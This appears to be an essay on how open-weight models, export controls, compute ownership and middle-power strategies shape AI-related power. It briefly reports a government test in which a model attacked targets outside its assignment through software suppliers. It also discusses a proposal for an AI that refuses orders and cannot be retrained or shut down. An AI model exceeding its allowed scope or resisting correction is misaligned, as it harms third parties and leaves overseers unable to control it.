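Running K3 also takes skill. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on running the model on an older type of chip, describes how a standard program for running models failed because of a memory bug, so the user had to get another one working. Google published instructions for Google Cloud customers. These help experienced engineers, but most people still couldn't run K3 at home.

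### A free model with conditions

Companies can use K3 internally without paying Moonshot. But under a new licence condition, quoted in full in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year, including its affiliates' earnings, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company of any size exceeds that limit.

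Most people will use K3 through one of these companies, so the condition limits K3's independence from Moonshot. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). A cloud company paying 30% would need to charge about 43% more than its own costs to break even.

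The condition may also explain why prices didn't fall immediately. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering an earlier open model, DeepSeek-V3, and found that competition between such companies pushes prices down. When Moonshot published K3, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot. K3 was still much cheaper than the best closed model, Fable 5, which cost $50 per million tokens written, according to Fortune (2026). But K3 cost more than three times as much as Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 and 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4.

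Investors seemed to expect other Chinese developers to lose the most from K3. Z.AI's shares fell by 28% and MiniMax's by 16%, while the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly American technology companies, fell by 1.5% (The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*). Technology shares were already falling, so K3 may not have caused all of these losses. K3's lead among open models was brief. By 22 September, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index (SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026).

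That suggests that a developer of open models can't easily keep much power over its customers, even with a restrictive licence. A customer that dislikes Moonshot's terms can switch to GLM or MiMo, or keep running its internal copy of K3.

### How the two governments responded

US officials accused Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable to make K3 and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government hadn't done so by mid-October and describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases. Anthropic introduced technical measures to make its models harder to copy.

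Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 made the model easier to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American law might treat downloading an open model as an exchange of information, which the government has less power to prohibit. A contract to pay Moonshot, however, is clearly a business deal. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American cloud companies would have to stop making such deals, though copies of the weights would still circulate.

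China then considered restrictions of its own. At a conference in July, Xi Jinping had called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. On 16 October his government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best, if they were trained on data that China considers important to its security or economy (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). K3 is large enough to meet the parameter threshold.

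The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it doesn't amount to a ban on open models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet. But they would then depend on a company in China, which downloading the weights avoids. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, before the government had settled the final rules.

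This is fairly good evidence for the competition thesis's claim that rivals will narrow access once it becomes valuable. The evidence is incomplete because neither government has stopped people from using open models, and American companies lobbied hard against restrictions. But supporters of open access can't count on Chinese developers to supply the best open models indefinitely.

### Who owns the computers

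Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the world's AI compute, and Moonshot approached all three about running K3. If K3 takes customers from OpenAI, much of the money may go to another large American company. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Colossus 2 could run roughly 30,000 copies of K3 on 16 chips each. A university that can afford one copy has access to the same model as Musk's company but gains far less power from it.

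The number of copies of a model each side can run matters more when the model's results improve with longer use. If an attacker can run 30,000 copies to search for flaws in a company's software, and the company can run only one to find them first, publishing the weights hasn't made the two sides equal. The number matters less for tasks such as translating a letter, where one copy is enough.

Nvidia is also gaining considerable influence over how open models reach people. In September it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models' weights, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download models need chips to run them. It could still favour models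 that work best on its own chips, for example by showing them first in search results.

Owning Hugging Face probably gives Nvidia less power than making chips does. If Nvidia removed a model, people who already had the weights could put them on another website within days, but nobody could replace Nvidia's chip supply that quickly.

Developers also need compute to train the next open model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said the company relies heavily on data centres outside China, and that losing all access to them could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

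The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts to apply at about 750 H200 chips, and one copy of K3 can run on 16. So the rule is much better at stopping Chinese companies from training a large model abroad than at stopping them from using one they already have. It could also mean fewer and later releases for people elsewhere who depend on Chinese developers to publish models. VOA reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5 and that the restrictions might delay it further.

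### Abilities that developers hold back

Closed developers sometimes give only a few customers access to their models' capabilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI instead planned to offer GPT-6 Astra widely, but with a public version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

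Government tests give a good reason for these limits. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates depend on both the models' capability and how closely they follow instructions, so they don't mean that Astra is almost five times better at hacking.

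Limited access can give defenders a head start. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a popular browser. If only the browser's developers can use the model, they can fix the flaw and send everyone an update before criminals learn about it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals can attack while the developers are still writing the fix. The head start ends when criminals can find the same flaw with an open model or a stolen copy of the closed one. If open models took about three months to catch up, as they did on some of Nagle and Yue's tests, a browser company could probably finish in time, but a factory that uses 15-year-old equipment might not.

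The same arrangement concentrates power in several ways. The developer chooses whose software becomes safer first, and a company it leaves out stays exposed for longer and may lose customers as a result. Its own staff can use the full model throughout, so they could, in principle, learn about weaknesses in banks, power companies or government offices before those organisations do. A shorter lag reduces this power but also gives defenders less time.

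Cotra's proposal that companies sell whatever they use internally would remove both the advantage and the head start. A better compromise might keep access limited but have an independent body, rather than the developer, choose the customers. The body could give priority to companies whose software many people rely on, publish its decisions and set an end date for each restriction. It could also require customers to report any flaws they find in other people's software. The public would get the same protection, and the developer would have less power over everyone else.

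### Attackers and defenders

Opponents of publishing very capable models argue that spreading this kind of power makes everyone less safe, because a few attackers could do great damage even if most people mean well. A developer that controls its model can refuse requests to write malicious software. Once it has published the weights, criminals can retrain their own copy to comply.

Attackers also need less than businesses do to make use of a model. A company that wants to compete with Microsoft needs customers, reliable service and lawyers who can negotiate with Moonshot over its licence, while a criminal can ignore the licence and needs chips, some skill and a victim. Open models may therefore increase the power to cause harm sooner than they increase the power to run a business or influence a government.

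The usual reply, that defenders need capable models too, is convincing in cybersecurity. A company knows its own systems, can examine them before an attacker does and can fix what it finds. It may also need an open model if it can't send confidential code to another company or if closed models refuse to discuss attacks. But a small hospital may not have anyone who can use the model or install the fixes. Giving it the weights doesn't solve that problem, but paying a security company to use them on its behalf might.

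The reply works less well for biological weapons, where Amodei's point about slow defences applies. Defenders can't protect people from a pathogen as quickly as they can update a browser. This seems a good reason to test models for dangerous biological abilities before publishing them, and to withhold any model that would give an attacker substantial new help.

The risk of releasing a new model depends on how much help it adds to what people can already get. RAND warns that open models and AI agents are already widespread and largely uncontrolled, so rules for a few frontier developers will miss much of the danger. If an existing open model can already write a certain kind of malicious software, withholding a slightly better one achieves little. But regulators could use the same reasoning to allow a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, so they would also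 need a limit on the total danger.

K3 is so large that most users will run it through a cloud company, which can watch for misuse and close accounts. This provides some protection for now, but it also keeps users dependent on that company. As chips improve and smaller models become more capable, more people will be able to run a strong model privately, which will make both surveillance and crime prevention harder.

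### Having a model and having a say

Having a copy of K3 doesn't give anyone a say in what Moonshot builds next. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stresses that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it open source. An open-source model also comes with enough information for people to study and change how it works. K3's users can modify their copy but may not know what data Moonshot used or why it made particular choices.

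Some companies can still use their access to develop their own products. Fortune reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines, an American company, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the first training data for its model Inkling. These companies now have more control over their products than they would have had with a closed model. They also have engineers, money and compute, which most of Moonshot's users lack.

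The developer still decides whether to publish a model. OpenAI and Google publish some models and keep their best ones closed. According to Interconnected, Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. A company may publish its models while it needs attention and stop once it has enough customers. To give the public a lasting say, a government would have to fund public development or give an outside body authority over what a company builds and releases. Neither would require publishing every model.

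Open access is most likely to reduce the power that a few model developers have over their customers. A company with several good open models to choose from doesn't have to accept a sudden price increase or a change that breaks its software. This supports the distribution thesis, because wider access can change who has power while developers still compete. But some of the power moves to chipmakers and cloud companies, and counting only the people who can download a model overstates the effect.

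Open models could strengthen a government against its citizens. Anthropic could object to some of the US Department of War's plans because the department wanted its model. A police ministry that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need a developer's cooperation. Citizens could use the same model to understand laws or organise opposition, but it wouldn't give them the power to order arrests. Courts and restrictions on surveillance would protect them better than access to the model's weights.

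Publishing models also wouldn't do much about a company that uses an unreleased one to speed up its research. Open models would catch up later, but by then the company might have used its advantage. Publishing the newest model immediately could prevent that, but it would also give attackers the same abilities before anyone had prepared. People who already have K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides, but they can't make either release its successor.

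## Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments, like Kimi K3's users, can use what American and Chinese companies release but have no say in what those companies build next. Even middle powers such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and Australia have no frontier developer of their own.

The two theses imply opposite strategies for these countries. If power comes from AI capability and promises of access break down under pressure, a middle power should build its own models while it still can. But if power depends on who may use AI and on what terms, a middle power can let others build the models and concentrate on getting good terms for using them.

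### The American cut-off of June 2026

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries in the weeks before 12 June. On that day the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

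The US government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

About two weeks later, the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign users had to wait until the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Australia's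 security agencies couldn't use Mythos either. The US government also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

Anthropic had chosen the fifteen countries, but the US government decided whether they could use the model. The interruption was short, perhaps because it hurt American customers as well as foreign ones. Foreign customers may not have that protection next time, since the government now has experience with a list of approved American users and could exempt those users from the start.

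Something similar happened in October with Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk's SpaceX provides in Ukraine. Musk said SpaceX had slowed it down. According to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), he also wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits to Starshield, the version owned by the US government, and Trump replied that it wasn't him. A customer in this position may not know whom to bargain with.

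### Building together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build some of their AI jointly. They would share what needs scale, such as big training runs, data centres and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. They would not try to match the United States, where five companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

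Governments would support the project mainly by promising to buy its products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. If they committed 1% of that, the project's companies would have €20 billion a year in orders and could borrow against them. Airbus succeeded partly because one company was responsible for delivering the aircraft and its first customers had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud, had a standards association but little money and no product, and it never produced a competitor to the large American providers.

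The programmes that exist so far are modest:

- In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. The EU and its member states offer up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The total is about $35 billion, or 5% of what the five American companies may spend this year. The first sites should open around mid-2028.
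- In Japan, 44 companies and other organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and to have a robotics model around fiscal year 2030.
- South Korea supports several groups of companies that compete to develop national models. Its science ministry reports that the country produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

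The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 national AI strategies but only a handful with investment in dedicated national compute.

A frontier model would cost far more. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and three million advanced chips. Noetra's planned cluster would have less than 1% as many chips, although they are newer than those Leicht had in mind. Leicht thinks the countries could afford the project, but doubts that any finance ministry would pay for it without a clear way to earn the money back.

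ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* describes a column by Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French developer Mistral. He argues that Europe should fund its own AI companies because the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off its users, whereas the internet used open protocols that nobody owned. Mistral would obviously benefit from European spending, but opponents of that spending have interests too. A trade body that mostly represents American companies commissioned research that estimated the cost of the EU's plans for sovereign AI at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate.

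A joint project could fail because its members can't agree on where to put the data centres or whose company should lead. It would also be subject to American influence, since it would run on Nvidia's chips and Washington could attach conditions to their export. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target is probably a new Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by America's allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

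The Brookings plan only partly follows the competition thesis. It would give its members a reserve and bargaining power, but a government that thinks only the strongest model can protect it still wouldn't have that model.

### Importing AI and using it well

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises most middle powers to buy frontier AI from abroad. He agrees with supporters of the competition thesis that countries need it, because their attackers will have models nearly as good as the best, and companies with weaker models may lose customers to foreign rivals. But he thinks a national developer that stays behind the frontier can leave a country worse off. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on one will be tempted to wait another year for it to succeed. It may also make ministries and companies use the inferior product, which puts them at the disadvantage that national AI was supposed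 to prevent.

Leicht describes three things that could go wrong for an importer, and what it could do about each:

- Suppliers may raise prices or sell foreigners a weaker version. A country can protect itself with software that works with several companies' models.
- They may ration access when compute is scarce, for example to save chips for their own training. Nobody can stockpile AI capability as they would oil, so the importer needs providers in several places and perhaps some data centres at home.
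- They may cut off access altogether. A country can run its most sensitive systems in secure domestic data centres, and a group of allies can keep a weaker developer such as Mistral as a shared reserve.

He wants governments to negotiate these terms for their whole economies, because an ordinary subscription guarantees very little. He also considers open models an unreliable substitute, since their developers may stop publishing them.

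The plan is weakest against a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks exporters would hesitate to impose one because it would do lasting damage to their country's credibility and their companies' business. The June order was a small test of this. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by November the company was preparing a stock-market listing that Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* put at $1.4 trillion. A short cut-off, at least, seems to do the exporter less damage than Leicht expects.

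*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is plausible if putting AI to use takes years. A country that reorganises its hospitals around last year's model might gain more than one that buys the newest model but runs its hospitals as before.

A country that uses AI well is also hurt more if its access is cut off. The seller would lose revenue too, but its loss might be much smaller. If the country provides 2% of a company's sales, a cut-off could stop half its ministries from working while hardly affecting the company. Importing countries would have more bargaining power if they negotiated as a group.

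### Supplying what the leaders need

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four routes to "sovereign AI", by which it means the ability to influence, develop and use AI in the national interest. A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places.

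Specialisation gives a country something to withhold. Dutch companies make the machines that print advanced chips, South Korean companies make the memory that goes with them, and Taiwanese companies make the chips themselves. Any of these countries could ask for access to the best models in return for continued supplies.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the value of controlling a chokepoint depends on how fast AI improves and on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. A country can manage with open models and has little need to bargain if progress is slow and the gap is small. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access, and supplying an essential part may be a middle power's best protection. They conclude that chokepoints are worth having in almost every scenario.

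The advantage may be temporary. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper on how states might respond to rapid progress in AI, estimates that the superpowers could replace these suppliers within a few years. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so those companies can't decide entirely for themselves who gets it. Brookings advises against using supplies as a threat at all, because doing so would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

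A few years would be a long time during an intelligence explosion, and nobody could replace a Dutch chip machine soon enough to matter. But a supplier would have to stop deliveries early, because the leader's existing chips would keep working.

Countries can also avoid committing to one superpower. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues, and mediate between competing systems of AI rules. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. This hedging works only while both superpowers tolerate it, and the draft State Department letter suggests that the United States may not.

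### Trading support for guaranteed access

A plan published by Forethought combines several of these ideas. It assumes that the United States needs its allies to beat China. It therefore recommends that middle powers help, but insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces.

The United Arab Emirates gave up the hope of full technological independence, invested heavily in American infrastructure and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. In return it got access to advanced models, according to Chatham House, which considers the country a valued partner because it had capital and energy to offer. Australia may get the chance to make a similar deal, since it is one of a few countries where Anthropic is considering building data centres to train its models.

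Forethought thinks access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically important. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to whoever has these other resources. This depends on competition among developers, and on factories and skills staying scarce even once AI and robots can reproduce them.

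The plan's main threat is that if the United States refused access, its allies would side with China, selling it their chips and chipmaking equipment and buying Chinese AI. Forethought acknowledges that few politicians would consider this today. It could also backfire, because if the American government believed the threat, it would have strong reasons to replace those suppliers quickly and share less with them in the meantime.

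Enforcing the promise is harder still, because once the United States had superintelligence it might no longer need allied chips and could then break its word. Forethought suggests that allies demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States did so. Its other safeguard is to have the superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

Forethought acknowledges that such a refusal would be binding only if the American government could never retrain the AI, replace it or turn it off, which would mean handing military and political power to a machine. Other countries would also struggle to verify it. A more realistic version would have middle powers press now for published rules on how military AI behaves because, like workers facing automation, they have the most bargaining power while the other side still needs them.

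### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping it wins the race to superintelligence. The strategy works only if the superpower wins, keeps control of what it builds, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty even though nothing forces it to.

The wager can have poor odds even if each step is likely to go well. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones had, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. At 90% for each step, it would succeed about 66% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

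However, a country that refuses the wager still faces most of the same dangers, including harm from a war or an uncontrolled AI, and dependence on the winner's mercy. Being an ally might even improve its chances of good treatment. The argument therefore makes a stronger case that the race is bad for middle powers than that alliances are a mistake. Its strongest point against an alliance is that a country that supplies its patron with chips and diplomatic support helps speed up the race that endangers it.

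*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The proposal doesn't assume that the superpowers would cooperate at first. The members would presumably need to use their place in the supply chain, which can delay the superpowers but probably not stop them. Every important supplier would also have to take part, and any one of them could earn a great deal by staying out.

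### Comparing importers with builders

If the competition thesis is right, countries that import AI will lose bargaining power, growth or security compared with those that build it. No middle power has built a frontier model yet, so there is none to compare the importers with. Japan and South Korea have national programmes but also import American AI. Both were rich and technically advanced before they started these programmes, so later success wouldn't prove that building AI had helped.

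Comparing importing countries would be more informative. Some have data centres that American companies need, or make a part that nobody else can supply, while others only buy subscriptions. If the distribution thesis is right, countries that negotiated better terms should keep their access in the next cut-off. A cut-off that applied to all foreigners regardless of those terms would support the competition thesis. The June order fits the second pattern because it applied to all foreign nationals, but it was a weak test because few countries had negotiated guarantees by then.

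The best evidence about bargaining power would be what exporters demand in return for AI. If the US government started asking for trade concessions or military bases, researchers could check whether countries with their own models refused more often. In June the government gave security as its reason for withdrawing access, so the episode is evidence that it can withdraw access but not that it uses access to extract concessions.

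Security may be easier to measure. Researchers could compare how quickly companies that kept the preview version of Mythos fixed serious software flaws with how quickly similar companies did so after losing the newer models. But eighteen days is probably too short to find a difference, and most attackers had also lost Fable and Mythos 5.

Growth will take longest. The EU's first gigafactories won't open until about 2028, and tariffs, energy prices and interest rates affect growth too. Cheap Chinese open models also reduce the difference between importing and building, since a country with neither a national model nor an American contract can still use them.

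Military software may provide an earlier comparison between relying on an American supplier and avoiding that dependence. NATO's top command uses Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data. Palantir says neither it nor the US government can switch Maven off. Germany and France have declined to adopt it for their own forces because they don't want to depend on an American supplier, and France has developed its own service, Arcadia. NATO declared Maven fully capable only in June 2026, so there has been little time to see which choice leaves a country better defended.

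## What earlier technologies show

Middle powers have not followed different AI strategies long enough for anyone to compare the results. Older technologies allow longer comparisons. Countries with very different institutions adopted railways, factory machines and oil drilling, and international rivalry grew and faded while these technologies spread.

### Rivalry and the adoption of technology

If competition forces states to adopt new technology, they should adopt it faster when competition is fiercer. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. In their theory, established businesses usually lobby against a technology that threatens them. A government that feels safe can give in, but one that might soon face a strong rival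 has more reason to refuse.

Nobody recorded the intensity of rivalry between states each year, so Milner and Solstad estimated it from how evenly states shared the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. When a few states held most of these, the others had little chance of winning a dispute and less reason to start one. Wars and military disputes were more common when power was spread more evenly.

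At the average level of concentration, the number of machines or other units per person grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6%. Over ten years, those rates produce increases of a little over 50% and a little over 70%. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption. The link between the two was about 20% stronger when the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy.

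The analysis uses more than 80,000 observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. World concentration has the same value for every country in a given year, so the test depends on a single history of 188 years. Many other things changed during those years. Allowing for the spread of democracy, for example, reduces the estimated effect by about a third in the worldwide comparison. Cause and effect are also hard to separate over long periods because world politics and technology change each other, as Drezner points out in *Technological change and international relations* (2019).

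Milner and Solstad add the case of Sweden, whose parliament for more than 25 years refused to pay for railways. Private investors had also tried and failed to build them. The Crimean War, which broke out in 1853, made Swedish politicians worry about the country's safety, and parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. The future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. Officers had known for years that trains could move troops, but the war made defense more urgent. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

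This is good evidence for one premise of the competition thesis, that states under threat will adopt a powerful technology despite opposition at home, much as Dafoe's theory predicts. It does not show that power then becomes concentrated. In these data, rivalry was strongest when many states had power, and it helped technology reach more people. Most countries could buy or copy foreign locomotives, so threatened states could catch up. Rivalry also left open who would own Sweden's railways, and politicians decided that the state would build the main lines.

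### Mass armies and the vote

Railways also changed how many people a government needed. Earlier armies had to take food from the surrounding land or bring it by wagon, so an army of millions would have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the armies of thirteen great powers in the years they were at war between 1600 and 2000.

France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that year, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the 18th century, was about two percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate missiles began to let governments strike from far away, the share fell by about as much as it had risen. Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in mobilization after 1789, although many scholars credit the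 French Revolution with creating the mass army.

The dates alone can't show that railways were the cause, because industry, medicine and much else changed in the same decades. Onorato and colleagues also looked at the length of each country's railways. An additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Differences in track account for most of the increase in army size after 1859, but for less than half of the increase in the share of people under arms. Research on railway ownership suggests that governments expecting war mostly took over existing lines and did not build more, which is evidence against the possibility that they built track because they wanted bigger armies. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970.

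To fill these armies, governments began to draft people who had previously avoided service. Austria-Hungary ended exemptions for the wealthy in 1868 and Russia did so in 1874. France, which had briefly ended them in the 1790s, did so again in 1905. Some earlier rulers had needed their own subjects much less because they could hire foreigners. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the soldiers under Swedish command came from abroad.

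Whether being needed gave ordinary men political power is a separate question. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, studied countries where some men still could not vote, from 1817 onwards. They estimated the chance that such a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year:

| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| **No conscription** | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
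| **Conscription** | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If the chance stayed the same from year to year, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with about 9% during four years of peace. War made no difference in countries that fought without conscripts. This fits the idea that governments grant rights when they need people to risk their lives, not merely when they face an external threat. In 1917, for example, Canada extended the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous people and soldiers under 21.

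The estimates come from only 47 extensions of the vote, and few of those happened during wars, so a handful of unusual cases could change the estimates considerably. In a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that governments also extended the vote when revolutions in neighbouring countries made them fear one at home. They found some evidence that war prompted reform as well.

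The gains were also limited. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other steps towards democracy, such as making the government answer to parliament. Germany let all men over 25 vote in 1871, but its chancellor still answered to the emperor. Conscription did not make coups less likely either. Conscripts helped to overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, although French conscripts refused to join a revolt against Charles de Gaulle. Conscripts may struggle to organise a refusal, and professional officers usually command them.

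This weakens the hope that ordinary soldiers will stop a coup, but it doesn't show that replacing them with machines would be harmless. The researchers compared conscripts with professional soldiers, who can also refuse orders, and had no example of an army without people.

After mass armies became less useful, Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. People can therefore keep a right after the need that helped them win it has gone. But both governments still depended on these men as workers and taxpayers, so the men lost only one of several kinds of leverage.

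Researchers have long disagreed about whether war strengthens citizens or their rulers. Rousseau's *War and Rights* contrasts two views. One is that a severe threat turns states into autocracies, and the other is that rulers who need people's service and money for war have to grant them rights. Automation would leave the threat in place, but rulers would need people less and so have less reason to grant them rights.

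### Who gained from new machines

Acemoglu and Johnson base their case against the productivity bandwagon on a thousand years of examples. In medieval England, lords and abbeys that owned mills could force peasants to grind their grain there for a fee. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton far more profitable in the American South after 1793. Planters responded by expanding slavery and moving enslaved people to new plantations, where many worked under even harsher conditions.

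These cases show that a technology can greatly increase output and leave the people who do the work no better off, or much worse off. They don't show what the same machine would have done under better institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson rely mainly on Britain's Industrial Revolution to show that, since the machines kept improving there while the institutions changed.

The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the early factories mostly replaced skilled workers with machines that women and children could operate for low pay. Later, railways and new industries created jobs that needed more skill. Workers also gained bargaining power as Parliament limited working hours, legalised trade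 unions and extended the vote.

The order of events is a problem for a purely political explanation. Wages began to rise faster around the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and trade unions did not have secure legal status until the 1870s. These reforms came too late to have started the faster growth, though they may have helped sustain it. Some earlier political decisions probably contributed. Parliament restricted child labour in factories in 1833, and in 1846 it repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive.

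Allen explains most of the change without politics. He argues that the new technology first increased the demand for machines and buildings, so profits had to take a larger share of income to pay for them. Once owners had accumulated enough capital, further investment raised the demand for workers, and wages caught up. Both explanations fit the broad pattern, and they are hard to separate using a single country's history.

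A more recent comparison, between German and American manufacturers, comes closer to holding the technology constant. The German manufacturers have installed more robots per worker, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that they also retrained more of the people whose tasks the robots took over. German workers elect councils in their companies and have seats on many company boards, which helped them get this retraining. But Germany's workforce was also ageing faster, so employers had their own reasons to keep experienced people. The comparison suggests that institutions can affect who benefits from a machine without keeping a country from using it, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in retraining they caused.

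### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries, give the greatest advantage to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. He disputes the competition thesis's usual assumption that a country gains power by being first.

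In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American companies used to make everything from sewing machines to bicycles. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use and adapt these tools, which mattered more than having the most brilliant engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. But the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy, and Japan never overtook it.

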